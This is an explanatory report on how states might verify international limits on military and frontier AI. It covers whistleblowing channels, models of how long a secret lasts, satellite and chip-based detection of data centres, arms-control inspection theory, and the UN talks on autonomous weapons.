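A 2019 case shows how much whistleblowing depends on the officials involved. An intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine, and the inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's legal advice. He released it in late September, more than two weeks after the inspector general had told congressional committees that it existed. Trump dismissed the inspector general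 the following April.

A report about a military AI project could also reach a committee that isn't allowed to discuss it. The defence secretary can limit notice of an exceptionally sensitive programme to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee, so other members and their staff may never have heard of it.

Unlike a company employee in California, an intelligence employee who suffers retaliation generally cannot sue, but can complain to an inspector general and then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case. The difference is larger for employees who go outside official channels. A company employee may face dismissal and a lawsuit, while an intelligence employee may face prosecution under the Espionage Act, which allows up to ten years in prison for each count. Courts do not let defendants argue that a disclosure served the public. In 2021 a judge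 sentenced Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, to 45 months in prison for giving a reporter classified documents about American drone strikes and the people they killed.

All of these routes also lead to the whistleblower's own government. If that government is running the project in breach of a treaty, the people entitled to know are abroad, and telling them would usually be a serious crime. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper evidence of the country's undeclared nuclear weapons in 1986. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

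A treaty could give whistleblowers a safer channel. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest programmes through which staff could make narrow, non-public disclosures, and interviews with people who work on AI. Neither needs new technology. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective either would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think both are likely to work. Vanunu's treatment supports the more cautious view, at least for states willing to pursue a whistleblower abroad.

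### How long can a group keep a secret?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a simple model of how a secret's survival depends on the number of people who know it. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, designed it to test conspiracy theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Suppose that *N* people know a secret, and that each has the same small probability *p* of exposing it in any one year, deliberately or by accident. The probability that at least one of them does so in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate of exposure, which gives the following chance that the secret comes out within *t* years:

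*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

His lowest estimate of *p* is about 4 in a million. If 10,000 people know a secret, the yearly rate is about 0.04. Over five years that adds up to 0.2, so the chance of exposure is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%. With 1,000 people it is about 2%, and with 50 people about 0.1%.

The formula works only if *N* stays the same. Grimes first applied it also to groups whose members gradually die, which gave the impossible result that the chance of a secret having come out could fall over time. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this by adding up the rate year by year instead of multiplying the latest rate by the whole period. The correction doesn't change the result for a constant group, and Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, restates the formula in its corrected form.

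Even in the corrected formula, the yearly rate can never exceed 1, so a secret shared by ten million people would have an implausible 37% chance of lasting a year. This limit makes almost no difference at the group sizes that matter for an AI project.

The estimate of *p* matters far more. Grimes derived it from three exposed secrets, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

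- The National Security Agency's PRISM programme collected internet users' data for about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it. This case gave the figure of 4 in a million.
- In the Tuskegee study, American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after penicillin had become available. This gave nearly the same figure.
- FBI managers ignored a staff scientist's warnings about unsound forensic tests for about six years. This gave 245 in a million, some 60 times as much.

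Using the FBI figure raises the estimated chance that a group of 1,000 people exposes a secret within five years from 2% to 66%. The estimate is too uncertain to base a treaty decision on.

Grimes considered his lowest figure generous to the people keeping the secret, because he overstated their number. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff, though far fewer knew about the programme, and this made each person look more discreet. But his sample could include only secrets that had been exposed, and the people keeping unexposed ones may be much more discreet than anyone in his three cases. The two errors work in opposite directions, and there is no way to tell which is larger. A reader quoted in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the paper's input values "completely unsupportable". That is fair criticism of the model as a forecast, but the model is more useful for seeing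 how quickly the risk of exposure falls as the group shrinks.

The American atomic bomb programme shows that the model also omits how much each worker knows and whom they tell. About 125,000 people worked on the bomb at the programme's height. With Grimes's lowest figure, a secret shared by that many people would have only about a 30% chance of lasting three years, yet the public learned of the bomb only when the United States used it. Most of the workers did not know what they were making, so far fewer people could have given the secret away. Some of those who did know, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, told the Soviet Union years before the American public heard of the programme.

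In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed, without an informant, that the United States and Britain were working on an atomic bomb, because their scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. The same clue would be weaker for AI, since the leading companies already publish little about how they train their best models. These companies also have AI write most of their code, which could let a secret project manage with fewer people, and so with fewer potential informants.

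### Chips, electricity and heat

Training a frontier model usually takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking those chips from the factory onwards instead of hoping to find secret data centres, partly because few companies can make them. Inspectors could count the chips when they leave the factory and again when they arrive, and ask about any that are missing.

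Smuggling and domestic chip production both weaken this method. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. If the Chinese government quietly took 50,000 of them, that would be less than 6% of the total, and outsiders probably wouldn't notice they were missing. A country that has to import its chips would find it harder to hide so many.

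The chips then need electricity. In 2025 a common estimate was that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with the equipment around them, needed about 130 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 100,000 American homes. The figure now depends heavily on who made the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI computing, converts other chips into "H100-equivalents" according to their speed. For every 100,000 H100-equivalents, its figures work out to about 120 megawatts for Google's chips in *Google Omaha* and about 210 megawatts for Huawei's in *Huawei Horinger*. Both count only the computing equipment, so cooling adds to them. A hidden cluster of Huawei's current chips would therefore give off considerably more heat than a cluster of Google's with the same computing power.

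Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts study such buildings using satellite images. Free, frequent, low-resolution images show when builders clear land and put on roofs. Commercial high-resolution images show the type and number of cooling units, and sometimes the fans on each one. Analysts use these details to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and so how much power the computers inside can use.

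Satellite images can also contradict an owner's claims. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported a satellite estimate that the data centre had only 350 megawatts of cooling, about a third of what it would have needed for the claimed 1 gigawatt.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Epoch AI's study of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, published in November 2026, illustrates what outsiders can learn without going inside. The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye ruled out the north zone because its roofs had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Four apparently complete buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for an estimated 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

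Epoch AI then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear around moving objects because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Cars were parked outside one building. Epoch AI concluded that three of the buildings were in use, together drawing about 170 megawatts, and that the fourth would probably start by late December.

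Satellites could not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips went into use four months after Huawei sold them. They estimated that there were about 105,000 of the newer 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equal to roughly 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

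Nobody was trying to hide Horinger. An official ceremony marked the start of construction in October 2023, Huawei published information about its servers, and the local government announced in September 2026 that the fourth building had completed an inspection step. Epoch AI also used a published figure for how full the area's server racks were. An analyst studying a secret site would have none of this information and would first have to find the site.

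Public coverage of less prominent data centres is patchy. The 13 American sites in Epoch AI's public database of large data centres held about 15% of the world's AI computing power when the database launched, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The database has since grown. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found that published figures for China's total data centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. They counted over 24 gigawatts across more than 1,000 facilities. A hidden 100-megawatt project would be well under 1% of that total.

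The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as an independent check on public lists of data centres, which vary in completeness and accuracy. Baker and colleagues likewise consider the images a supplement to stronger methods. Intelligence agencies have better satellites than Epoch AI and can combine them with intercepted messages and informants, so they may detect a project that the public cannot. But a government that finds one may keep it secret to protect its source.

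### Smaller, slower and scattered projects

A developer can avoid building anything as conspicuous as Horinger by using fewer chips for longer. Training a model with 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in the American state laws, takes about a month on 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, and uses 130 megawatts. With 10,000 chips it takes about ten months but uses only 13 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre might use.

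An undeclared project could also divide the work among smaller sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would have the same total computing power as a single 100,000-chip cluster, and each would draw about 6.5 megawatts. The sites would have to keep exchanging model updates over long distances, which slows training and creates network traffic that somebody might notice. But researchers are finding ways to train with less communication, and Scher and Thiergart expect such advances to let many data centres work as one. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

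Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing power. If the amount needed fell by two thirds each year, a project that took 130 megawatts today would take about 43 next year, 14 the year after and less than 5 in the third year. This would help a state that wanted one forbidden ability and could wait for the power requirement to fall. It would help less in a race to build the world's best model, because competitors would use the same improvements on much larger clusters.

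These options have drawbacks. A slow project may finish too late to be useful, and one spread across twenty sites needs guards, technicians and suppliers at each. Every additional person who learns what the chips are for could leak it, though a careful state would keep that from most staff and suppliers.

### What can outsiders conclude from silence?

If a search finds no undeclared project, that is some evidence that none exists. The evidence is stronger if the searchers would have been likely to notice such a project. An example with invented numbers shows how to calculate how much stronger.

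Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a hidden project. It has four sources of information: reports from insiders, chip sales, satellite images and intercepted communications. Each would detect a real project 30% of the time, independently of the others, and none ever raises a false alarm. A real project would escape all four with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. If there is no project, silence is certain. By Bayes' rule, the government's new estimate is

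(0.10 × 0.24) ÷ (0.10 × 0.24 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 2.6%

Finding no evidence in any of the four sources lowers the estimate to about a quarter of its earlier value. It would fall much less if the sources were weaker or tended to miss the same projects.

| Assumption about the four sources | Chance that a real project escapes all four | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Each detects 30% of projects, independently | 24% | 2.6% |
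| Each detects 10% of projects, independently | 66% | 6.8% |
| Half of projects are careless (each source detects 55%) and half are well hidden (each detects 5%) | 43% | 4.5% |
| Each detects 30%, but all four succeed or fail together | 70% | 7.2% |

In the third case, each source still detects 30% of projects on average, but it is less reassuring when none of them detects anything, because the same precautions defeat every source. A state that moved its chips into an existing military base, for example, would avoid new construction and could staff the project with people already used to secrecy. Baker and colleagues describe their proposed layers of verification as largely independent, but whistleblowing, interviews and informants all rely on people who work on AI, and a state that frightened those people could weaken all three at once.

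A detection rate of 30% may also be too high for insiders. With Grimes's lowest figure, 1,000 insiders would have only a 2% chance of exposing a project within five years, although with his highest the chance would be 66%.

The starting estimate also matters. A government that initially put the chance of a hidden project at 50% would still put it at 19% after four good, independent sources reported nothing. It might reasonably refuse to limit its own AI at those odds, while a more trusting government with the same evidence would accept limits.

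Sources can also raise false alarms. Suppose each one reports a project 10% of the time when none exists. If just one of the four reports a project, the government's estimate of the chance that the project exists rises only from 10% to about 14%. The government would need a way to follow up the report, such as asking the rival to explain a particular building or let inspectors in.

### Finding the building but not the model

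Epoch AI has located a data centre in Inner Mongolia that it estimates has 221 megawatts of computing equipment, more than Huawei's operating capacity at Horinger. But Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that the chips are "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok. VNET, whose campus it is, has said that it handles work related to training language models, but this doesn't reveal which models or for whom. Epoch AI marks the user as speculative even for Google's site in Omaha.

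An undeclared project might not need its own building, because it could rent chips in a publicly known data centre under the name of a company with an innocent reason to use them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a "know your customer" scheme, in which cloud companies check who is renting their machines. Such a scheme could identify the customer, or at least the name on the account, but it might not show what the customer was using the chips for.

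Power use offers some clues, because training a model and answering users' questions can draw electricity in different patterns. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to distinguish such activities by power use alone if a well-funded state were trying to disguise them, although temporary access to the code would help. Outsiders would need permission to inspect the site, or an employee willing to describe the work. Huawei's documents indicate that the servers at Horinger suit both training and running models, so even an exact chip count would not show which they were doing.

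## Can states verify limits on AI without exposing their secrets?

Since satellites cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing, two states that agreed to limit AI would have to let each other look inside. An inspector who looks closely enough to catch cheating might also learn military secrets or copy a valuable model. Researchers have proposed ways to check compliance while revealing very little else about a site, but most need years of development. The main UN talks on military AI have concentrated on other questions.

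### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why states keep paying for arms races when they could agree to stop and save the money. They think the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by giving the other side enough access. But that access also exposes other secrets, since someone who searches a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

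In their model, state A watches state B, which could arm itself. A could respond with war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. In each round, A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing, and B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm secretly. A deal has to meet two requirements.

The transparency requirement is that secret cheating must not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*N* − *P*) − *k*

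Here τ is the chance that A detects secret arming in a given round, λ is the chance that the arming succeeds in that round, and *k* is the cost of arming. *N* is what B could expect to get once armed, and *P* is what it would get if A caught and punished it. *S* is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict, and A can offer it to B as a reward for compliance. The discount factor δ, slightly below 1, makes future gains count for less than present ones. The left side is the reward B risks losing, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, and the right side is what B stands to gain.

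The security requirement is that A must not be tempted to exploit what its inspectors learn:

*v* + δ*W* + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*C*] − *k* ≤ *v*/(1 − δ)

*W* is what A would get from a conflict after inspecting B, *C* is what B would get with no deal, and *v* is the value at stake in each round, which Coe and Vaynman set to 1. The right side is the total value the two states can share, now and later. The left side combines what A could get by attacking while B is open to inspection with what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. If the left side is larger, no division of the value will keep both states in the deal.

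If inspectors learned only whether B was complying, *W* would stay the same however closely they looked. Coe and Vaynman show that some level of inspection would then support a deal, no matter how tempting cheating was. Deals become impossible when *W* rises quickly with τ.

### When no level of inspection works

To see how this happens, suppose 10 points are at stake in each round and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so the whole future is worth 100 points (all numbers here are invented). A conflict would leave A with 50 points and B with 30, and destroy the other 20. Secret arming reduces B's payoff by 1.8 points a round and has a 20% chance of success, which would raise what B could get to 80. A can detect the arming only through inspections, because its satellites and spies detect nothing by themselves. But each extra 10 percentage points of detection also shifts 4 points of the conflict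 payoff from B to A, because A learns where B is weak.

At 30% detection, B risks losing 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) × 20 = 7.9 points by cheating and stands to gain 0.9 × 0.2 × (80 − 18) − 1.8 = 9.4, so it cheats. B stops benefiting from cheating only when detection reaches 50%. At that level, A could get 70 points from a conflict, and the two states' alternatives to the deal add up to 107 points, but there are only 100 to share. B can safely accept at most 30% detection.

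Now suppose somebody invents a technique that detects just as much cheating but reveals half as much about everything else.

| Inspection | Detection per round | B's expected loss from cheating | B's expected gain from cheating | Combined value of breaking the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 7.9 | 9.4 | 100 | B cheats |
| Ordinary | 50% | 10.8 | 10.8 | 107.2 | A exploits what it learned, or B expels the inspectors |
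| Less revealing | 50% | 10.8 | 9.0 | 98.2 | Both keep the deal |

With the less revealing technique, any detection rate between about 33% and 60% supports a deal.

The United States and the Soviet Union found such a technique in the 1980s, when they negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles. Washington first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and radar. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed a sensor at the gate of a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The sensor could still have missed some cheating, but both governments decided the protection was good enough and signed the treaty in 1987.

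The theory also fits the years between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards and so could be monitored without inspectors. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections that would have shown how few military supplies it had, a shortage one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

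Coe and Vaynman chose these cases for their variety, so the cases show that the trade-off arises in very different settings, but not how often it decides the outcome. In a 2026 book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues that domestic political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can help adversaries reach an agreement.

### Checking a declared data centre

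A declared site is one that a state has reported to the other parties. Baker and colleagues divide verification at these sites into checking that models and their outputs were produced in the way the state says, and checking that they have the required properties. For example, a treaty might require a model to pass tests of whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction. The table draws on the study by Baker and colleagues and on Scher and Thiergart, who cover many of the same methods.

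| Method | What it can show | What it may expose | Readiness | How a cheat might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and watching them with cameras | How many AI chips a site has, and that they stay there | The site's size and layout | Usable now | Leave some chips off the list |
| Location reports from the chips | Roughly where each chip is | Little else | Needs more secure chips | Extract a chip's secret key |
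| Activity logs kept by the chips | What the chips have run | Models, code and data, if the logs leak | Has unsolved technical problems | Tamper with the chip or build in a back door |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Models and data, if the device leaks | Needs development and possibly new hardware | Tamper with the device or disguise the work |
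| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether the amount of activity fits the declaration | How busy the site is | Can be added to existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved | Imitate the power use of permitted work |
| Re-running samples of declared work | That the work produced the declared result | Code, data and model weights | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Submit work designed to pass the check |
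| Supervised testing of a model | How that model performs | The model and the test questions | Simple versions are close, but may not resist a determined state | Test one model and use another |

Location reports rely on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. If the reply arrives within 20 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 3,000 kilometres away, and several servers together can narrow the area. Anyone who extracts the key can make another device answer in the chip's place. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it was preparing optional software to help show where its chips are. Optional software might help a company find stolen chips, but it would not stop a government from hiding chips.

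Logs kept by the chips could reveal more than any other method about how a site uses them. But each state would have to trust hardware that its rival may have designed or made. A separate device avoids part of this problem because engineers from both states can examine it before installation. In one family of designs, a secure processor sits beside each AI chip, takes snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the declared work. A sealed enclosure destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. The processor could report only whether the work matched. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

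They also favor a cruder method that requires no access to code. Inspectors would let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection could carry a model's answers to users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when many groups train a model together. The method would work less well if researchers found ways to train with less communication, and somebody would still have to check for hidden cables.

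"Compute accounting" treats chip time rather like money. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations. A run that size takes about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. A site with 100,000 of these chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, 10.8 million remain unexplained, far too few for a banned run. But the unexplained hours would be enough for one after seven such periods, or after just one period if ten similar sites worked together. Inspectors would therefore have to add up unexplained hours across sites and over time.

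Inspectors could check the 95% by re-running randomly chosen pieces of the declared work. If a fraction *f* of the pieces are false and inspectors re-run *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false piece is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Re-running 60 pieces would give inspectors about a 95% chance of catching a state that had falsified 5% of its work, but only about a 45% chance if it had falsified 1%. The formula assumes that a false piece always fails the check. In practice, the same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs, so inspectors have to accept small discrepancies, which a cheat could try to exploit. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem.

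The re-running needs the developer's code, data and weights, so neither state would accept it happening in a data centre that the other controlled. Scher and Thiergart call a jointly trusted facility "a tall order". A small one might be enough, because it would re-run only samples.

Inspectors also need to know that the model they test is the one the state uses. A short digital fingerprint, calculated from the weights, can confirm this without revealing them. Some Nvidia chips already have a protected mode that could run the test using only code both sides had approved, while keeping the weights and the test questions hidden. A model that passed might still have dangerous abilities, because nobody yet knows how to test reliably for many of them. A state would also be far more cautious about admitting a rival's inspectors than Anthropic and OpenAI were about inviting METR's staff.

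Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in such checks, though they expect that the methods based on chips and attached devices could still be evaded until research makes substantial progress. They recommend pilot programmes and hiring people to try to defeat the equipment. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because governments that wanted an agreement badly enough could make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests this might fail because more physical access is what a worried state is least willing to give.

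### A treaty with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist,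 defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Inspections would probably have made the deception harder. British and American specialists who visited four Soviet sites in January 1991 saw strong signs of weapons work, even though their hosts had tried to hide it. But Pasechnik had already told them what to look for, so earlier inspectors might have noticed less.

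Governments later spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors. American officials argued that the system would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they thought it would fail both requirements.

### What Iraq hid, and what it would not show

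Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from international inspectors in the 1980s. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared and found nothing wrong with it. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb elsewhere, including in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre that the inspectors were visiting. The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

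The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that it adopted in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare more of its nuclear activities, including research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can test dust for traces of secret enrichment and enter any building at a nuclear site, sometimes with only two hours' notice. The protocol also lets states protect secrets, for example by covering sensitive equipment during a visit, as long as inspectors can still find out what they need to know. About 140 states have brought it into force.

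An AI treaty that covered only declared data centres would repeat the mistake made at Tuwaitha. Inspectors could check every chip-hour in one building and still miss what was happening in the building next door. They would need the right to visit sites the state had not declared, where it would most fear espionage.

Iraq's behaviour after 1991 shows how strong that fear can be. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The worst disputes concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that managed both his personal security and the hiding of weapons. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials worry that the inspectors' latest demands will endanger the regime. American officials mostly took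 the obstruction as proof that Iraq still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq would have accepted full inspections if the inspections had not threatened Saddam, and that there would then have been no war. Their claim about inspections is more convincing than their claim about the war, because some American officials wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found. Those officials also had some reason to be suspicious, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995.

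A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state is complying, but it could still be used for spying, as the CIA used United Nations inspectors in Iraq. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could do some of the inspecting, by examining a rival's model and reporting only its conclusion. But both governments would have to be sure that nobody had trained the system to favour the other, and nobody can yet inspect a large model well enough to rule that out.

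### Why AI is harder to count than uranium

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium to check whether any is missing. But a model's weights are a file that a state can copy in minutes, and deleting one copy in front of an inspector does not prove that no others exist. Inspectors therefore have a better chance of tracking chips than models. If a treaty has to control the model itself, Scher and Thiergart suggest securing a data centre so that the weights cannot leave, and monitoring it closely.

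Copying also makes a leak worse. A spy who obtains a missile's design still needs a factory, skilled workers and several years to build the missile, but stolen weights work on any suitable set of chips. In the model's terms, an AI inspection that leaked the weights could raise *W* a great deal within hours.

Military and civilian AI often run on the same hardware. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general problem of limiting a military technology without losing its valuable civilian uses. The same chip can help design medicines and rank targets on the same day, so counting chips cannot show whether a state is obeying a rule about military use. Governments between the world wars had the same problem with airliners and bombers, although converting a factory took much longer than loading different software.

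The difficulty of verifying a treaty depends heavily on what it limits. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on making nuclear material, which involves a few large, slow plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which a state could do quickly at many military bases. By the same reasoning, a limit on the largest training runs should be easier to check than a limit on what armies do with finished models, because even a small unit with a few computers can use one to choose targets.

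A limit that inspectors can verify may still fail to prevent dangerous AI models. Training keeps getting more efficient, so developers need less and less computing power to build such a model. Inspectors could truthfully report that everyone had complied with a cap on computing power, even though the cap had become too high to prevent dangerous models. Baker and colleagues distinguish whether states can verify a technical rule from whether the rule achieves its political purpose.

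AI is easier to inspect than missiles in one respect, because a sealed computer can examine a secret file, answer a single question about it and erase everything else, while a human inspector cannot forget a secret missile part. If engineers can build such devices and rival states come to trust them, AI inspections could reveal less than the factory-gate sensor did. Baker and colleagues warn that the same equipment could be abused to concentrate power, especially if it can also switch chips off, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

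### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The most advanced international talks on military AI concern lethal autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal.

On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts adopted a report on autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the presentation of the report to a preparatory meeting by the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. He said the agreed points define the weapons, confirm that the laws of war apply, require human judgement and control, reduce risks over a weapon's lifetime and deal with responsibility, but he did not mention verification.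 Austria complained that a few delegations had made major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), also thought the report understated the group's progress, but considered it a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provides for no inspections. Under it, each state should review the legality of its own weapons and must have internal procedures for investigating possible violations. The draft encourages states to exchange information about their legal reviews, but only voluntarily and with allowance for national security and trade secrets. It would also let a state keep the "minimum quantity necessary" of weapons that cannot be used lawfully, for training and for developing defences, and nobody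 outside that state would count them.

States and organisations that want stricter rules have mostly asked for stronger bans. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Neither proposal deals with verification.

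Inspectors would struggle to check such rules. A drone that waits for a person's approval and one that attacks by itself may differ only in a software setting, which an operator could change after the inspectors left. To check the setting properly, inspectors would need to see code that might also reveal how the drone recognises its targets and how to fool it. A sealed record of each attack would expose less, because a state could open the record of one disputed strike to show whether a person had approved it and keep the rest closed. According to the ICRC's paper, the July draft of the experts' report required the weapons' operation to be traceable. That would help with such records, though an army that can trace its own weapons' operation would not necessarily disclose the records to a rival.

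A treaty can do some good without inspectors. The same convention's ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and states have largely obeyed it since 1995. But soldiers blinded by a laser would be evidence of a violation, while the victims of a drone strike could not tell whether a person or a program had chosen them.

The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers prevented one, although the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to it. The parties instead gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided,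 called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the outcome.

Other international texts offer little more. The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence. The United States launched a declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is voluntary and includes no inspections. According to a United Nations report, a committee of the UN General Assembly considered a draft resolution in 2025 on the risks of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the Assembly's resolutions cannot oblige a state to admit inspectors.

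The expert group could still add verification to its draft in 2027 or 2028. Russia told the September meeting that each state should choose for itself how to keep humans in control of these weapons, and under the consensus rule it could block inspections on its own.
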